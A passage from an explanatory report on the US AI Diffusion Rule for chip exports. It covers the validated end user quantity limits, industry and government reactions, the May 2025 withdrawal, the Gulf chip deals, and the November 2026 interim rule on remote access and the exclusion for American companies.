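Glueck also complained that the 18 partner countries would have to compete for whatever computing power an American UVEU had left after using its allowances in the United States and Tier 2. That would be 25 percent of its total if the company used its full Tier 2 allowance. But the company did not have to use that allowance, and companies from the partner countries could still buy chips for use in Tier 1 under the AIA exception.

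### Leased chips, changing totals and new chips

The limits covered only chips a company owned, so a company could have used more computing power abroad by renting it. If Microsoft had reached 7 percent in Malaysia, it could have rented time on chips that a Malaysian NVEU owned and ran. It could also have operated chips owned by another UVEU, which would have counted toward the owner's limits and not Microsoft's. The owner would in that case have needed room under its own 7 percent limit, so a small leasing company couldn't have offered much.

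Renting computing power in the United States had the opposite effect. If a company used 1,000,000 H100-equivalents but rented 400,000 of them from other companies in the United States, its limits were based on the remaining 600,000. It could then place only 42,000 in one Tier 2 country, while a company that used the same amount but rented none could place 70,000.

A company could also have gone over a limit without sending anything abroad. If the company with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents had 70,000 in Malaysia and then retired 100,000 in the United States, its limit in Malaysia would fall to 63,000. BIS did not say whether it would have had to remove the excess 7,000. The words "transfer or install" suggest that it only had to stop adding chips, but a cautious company would have left some room below the limit.

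Rhodium Group warned that the rule's percentages and chip ceilings could become obsolete as AI systems changed. The fixed ceilings had the bigger problem. CSIS calculated that an allocation of 50,000 H100s is equivalent to about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, and that the 320,000 H100s allowed to an NVEU in 2027 are equivalent to about 84,400. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing around $1 billion, could use up a country's entire allocation.

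A UVEU's allowance would have grown as it upgraded its chips, but the order of the upgrades mattered. One GB300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. If the company with 1,000,000 H100s replaced its 70,000 in Malaysia first, it could install only about 18,500 GB300s there. Once it had upgraded the rest of its fleet, it could have 70,000 GB300s there. The limits gave companies a reason to put their newest chips in Tier 1 first, which BIS may well have welcomed.

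Chips below the threshold did not count towards the limits. One was the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made to comply with the controls on China. Heim said on ChinaTalk that anyone anywhere could buy as many H20s as they wanted. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, said on the same programme that he considered the chip good enough for inference. A UVEU at its limit in Malaysia could have kept adding H20s to serve customers there, though it would have needed more chips and electricity to do the same work than it would with more powerful ones.

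## Reception, withdrawal in May 2025 and repeal in November 2026

Most public critics of the AI Diffusion Rule attacked its country groups and how quickly BIS had issued it. Few discussed UVEU status by name, though some objected to the limits that came with it.

### Responses from January to May 2025

Nvidia objected the day BIS released the rule. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, said in a company statement that the Biden administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret, and that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The point about gaming computers was weak, because an exception let sellers ship gaming cards to most of the world without a licence. Nvidia had a better commercial reason to object, because the rule would have let it keep selling freely to UVEUs but capped how much other buyers in Tier 2 countries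 could order.

The trade associations complained mainly about the process. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it was deeply disappointed that BIS had made such a large change days before a new president took office and without meaningful input from industry. A week earlier, the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents many large technology companies, had asked Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo not to rush the rule out. BIS invited comments until May 15, but the rule was already in effect.

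The European Commission objected to the tiers, which placed only ten of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1. Two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Morrison Foerster reported that European officials feared losing access to chips they needed. Within the EU's single market, a French cloud company could have applied for UVEU status but a Polish one could not have, and a French UVEU could have placed no more than 7 percent of its computing power in Poland.

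Microsoft came closest to judging the UVEU conditions directly. In January its president, Brad Smith, said he was confident the company could meet the rule's security standards and keep serving customers worldwide. In late February he published a much more critical post urging the Trump administration to change the rule. He objected to the quantity limits on American companies' data centers in Tier 2, which he said included friends such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel. He argued that customers there would worry about their supply and turn to China. For a company like Microsoft, those limits were mostly the UVEU percentages, which Oracle had attacked in January.

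In April, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and asked him to withdraw the rule. They warned that foreign buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers.

Some AI developers wanted to keep the rule in an amended form. In recommendations sent to the Commerce Department on April 30, Anthropic supported the controls but proposed letting Tier 2 countries with secure data centers obtain more chips through agreements between governments. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that Tier 2 buyers could place without a licence, then about 1,700 H100s a year, because smugglers could split a large purchase into small ones. OpenAI had suggested in March that the government keep the three tiers but admit more countries to the first. Neither proposal focused on UVEU status. Both companies bought or rented computing power rather than selling chips, so the rule threatened their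 revenue less than Nvidia's.

Defenders of the rule answered the warning about China by pointing out that Chinese companies made too few advanced chips to replace American ones abroad. The Trump administration's own evidence supported them, at least in the short run. In June 2025, after stopping enforcement of the rule, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most of them within China. The supply argument is a weaker answer to Microsoft's longer-term worry, since countries choosing a supplier for the next decade may care more about who will reliably sell to them than about who has chips in stock.

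### The announcement of May 13, 2025

A few days before formally announcing the withdrawal, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and would publish a replacement later. Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce the existing rule in the meantime.

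BIS said the requirements would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and that treating dozens of countries as second-tier would have harmed relations with them. These reasons concerned the tiers and the paperwork, and BIS did not say whether it objected to the idea of approving trusted cloud companies in advance.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance on preventing diversion. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* lists some of the warning signs BIS told sellers to look for, such as sudden jumps in orders, residential delivery addresses and buyers whose data centers lacked the necessary infrastructure. BIS was therefore relying on sellers to check their customers, whereas under the UVEU programme it would have checked large buyers itself.

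To repeal a regulation, a US agency has to publish a new rule in the Federal Register; a press release is not enough. BIS did not publish one for another 18 months, so the worldwide licence requirement, the exceptions and the UVEU conditions all stayed in the printed regulations. When BIS eased its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* noted that the formal rescission still had not happened.

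### The Gulf agreements

President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on May 13, the day of BIS's announcement, and went on to the United Arab Emirates later that week. American companies announced large chip deals in both countries during the trip. Nvidia said it would sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300s. The American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would operate much of the computing power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

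These plans would have been very hard to carry out under the January rule. American companies would have received 400,000 chips a year in one Tier 2 country. To stay within the 7 percent limit after just the first year's deliveries, they would have needed about 5.7 million chips of the same kind worldwide.

The deals still required export licences, which came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each approval was equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, more than the NVEU ceiling of 100,000 that would have applied at the time.

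The Gulf approach and the UVEU programme both relied on trusted companies and security conditions. They differed mainly in that UVEU conditions were the same for all applicants, who would have known most of them beforehand. A negotiated deal could be larger and could include things BIS had no power to demand through a standard application, such as Gulf investment in the United States. It was also less predictable, and a country of less interest to Washington could not expect similar terms. Negotiations continued after the first licences, and BIS announced a further easing of export controls for the Emirates in July 2026.

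### Replacement drafts

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft rule that would have required licences for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. The draft would have temporarily exempted companies headquartered in the United States and a few dozen friendly countries. BIS did not issue it, but the rule of November 2026 used a similar approach.

The government posted a broader draft rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", on a White House review site on February 26, 2026, then withdrew it in March. Reuters saw a document showing that officials had considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. This would have made something like the Gulf bargain a general policy. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement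 within the administration.

The government's regulatory agenda also listed a separate project to formally repeal the 2025 framework, and that project remained in place after the March withdrawal, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*.

### Problems with the unenforced text

The delay caused trouble because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved older requirements as well as adding new ones. Since November 2023, BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the January rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS said it would not enforce the rule, companies could ask whether non-enforcement also covered the requirement in its new location.

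On May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement, BIS said in guidance that the older requirement still applied. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* attributes the guidance to questions from industry.

NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the May 2025 announcement had created an opening for Chinese firms outside China, and that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped through it. The new guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed that the opening had existed. The officials may be right about the law, since BIS had never said it was abandoning the 2023 requirement, but sellers who honestly believed they needed no licence could still have shipped chips.

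A similar problem affected chip factories. In January 2025 BIS had told factories to presume that advanced chips they made were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. BIS was responding to the case of Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and diverted them to Huawei. The worldwide licence requirement that made this presumption effective had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned Kessler in August that factories might therefore read the non-enforcement policy as covering the presumption too. Moolenaar, who had supported the decision not to enforce the rule, suggested that BIS either issue more guidance or repeal the rule and restate the factory requirement separately.

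BIS's promise not to enforce the rule protected companies from penalties, but it did not settle whether they could still claim the rule's benefits. BIS still required licences for exports to the Gulf, so an American cloud company building in Saudi Arabia might still have wanted UVEU status after May 2025, and the rule's text still offered it. It is unclear whether BIS would have processed an application, or whether a company would have wanted to spend money on FedRAMP High assessments for a status the agency had promised to abolish.

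Other parts of the rule also remained in the regulations. In May 2026, BIS's *Part 748* still described how AI developers could ask the agency to confirm that their model weights were not controlled, although nobody was enforcing the control on model weights.

### The interim final rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. BIS (2026) described the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

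The November 2026 rule was another interim final rule. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce used its powers under a 2018 export control law to skip prior notice and comment. The chip industry had complained about a similar lack of consultation in January 2025. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until January 19, 2027.

The repeal covered most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. A chip made for Nvidia in Taiwan can therefore still be subject to US controls wherever it goes, but it no longer needs a licence for every country. BIS restored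 the older, narrower list of destinations, which includes much of the Middle East, and added five countries to it.

There is less evidence about the validated end user programme itself. In *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) writes that BIS removed the Data Center VEU framework from section 748.15. The article is an investment newsletter that recommends Nvidia shares, but this detail is consistent with the wider repeal. If he is right, BIS did not restore the October 2024 version of the programme, and data centers lost this route altogether. The conditions in supplement no. 10 would then no longer apply to any company.

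#### Remote access

The new rule's main control concerns the customers of data centers. A seller now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center abroad that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in Tier 3 countries. This applies wherever abroad the data center is, including a site in Norway that rents to Chinese companies, though Johnson described it as a restriction on data centers in the embargoed countries.

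The threshold of 12 million TPP, about 758 H100s or 200 GB300s, is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule let any buyer outside Tier 3 import each year without a licence. BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that share work and data over a network, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's work across them. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt.

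This changed BIS policy. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over the internet. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so this part of the rule may well be disputed.

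The UVEU conditions were looser than the 2026 rule on this point, because they let a company rent chips to most Chinese customers for inference. An American data center in Malaysia could have rented 5,000 H100s to a Chinese shopping company to run a chatbot. Under the 2026 rule, it would need a licence to receive more chips for that purpose.

#### The exclusion for American companies

The five added countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

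Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, do not need the new licence for these countries if the company sending the chips files certain reports. Gayed says that the reports are monthly and that the first were due on December 1, 2026.

| | UVEU status | Exclusion for US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Companies from the United States and 18 partners | Companies from the United States |
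| Where | Every country outside Tier 3 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| Approval in advance | Application to BIS | None |
| Limits on quantity | 25 percent outside Tier 1 and 7 percent in any one country there; for US companies, 50 percent outside the United States | None in BIS's summary |
| Security conditions | FedRAMP High, guards, staff vetting and others | None in BIS's summary |
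| Reports | Four a year, from the validated company | Monthly, from the sender of the chips |

Under the exclusion, the American company that wanted 30,000 H100s in Brazil no longer needs the very large fleet elsewhere, the approved application or the security measures that UVEU status required. Its supplier can ship the chips and report them, as long as the data center does not provide too much computing power to Chinese customers. Oracle no longer has to stay under the 7 percent limit in Malaysia.

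Allied companies did worse in these five countries. A Japanese cloud company could have become a UVEU on nearly the same terms as an American one, but the exclusion does not cover it, so it needs a licence to build in Brazil. It is better off in a country such as Poland, which the older licence requirements did not cover. Local companies in the five countries also need licences, so those that want computing power quickly will often find it easier to rent it from an American cloud company, much as CSIS expected under the 2025 rule.

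The 2026 rule does not benefit American companies in every country. In Saudi Arabia, the older licence requirement applies and the exclusion does not. A UVEU could have brought chips into the country without individual licences, but under the 2026 rule an American company there must apply for licences or rely on whatever the two governments negotiate.

The exclusion makes sense if the main danger is that a local buyer will pass chips to China, since American cloud companies have much to lose from doing that. It protects less against theft of models or seizure by a host government, risks that the UVEU security conditions and percentage limits were partly meant to address. BIS should learn from the monthly reports how many chips American companies are sending to Malaysia, for example, but the exclusion gives it no ceiling to enforce if the number becomes very large.
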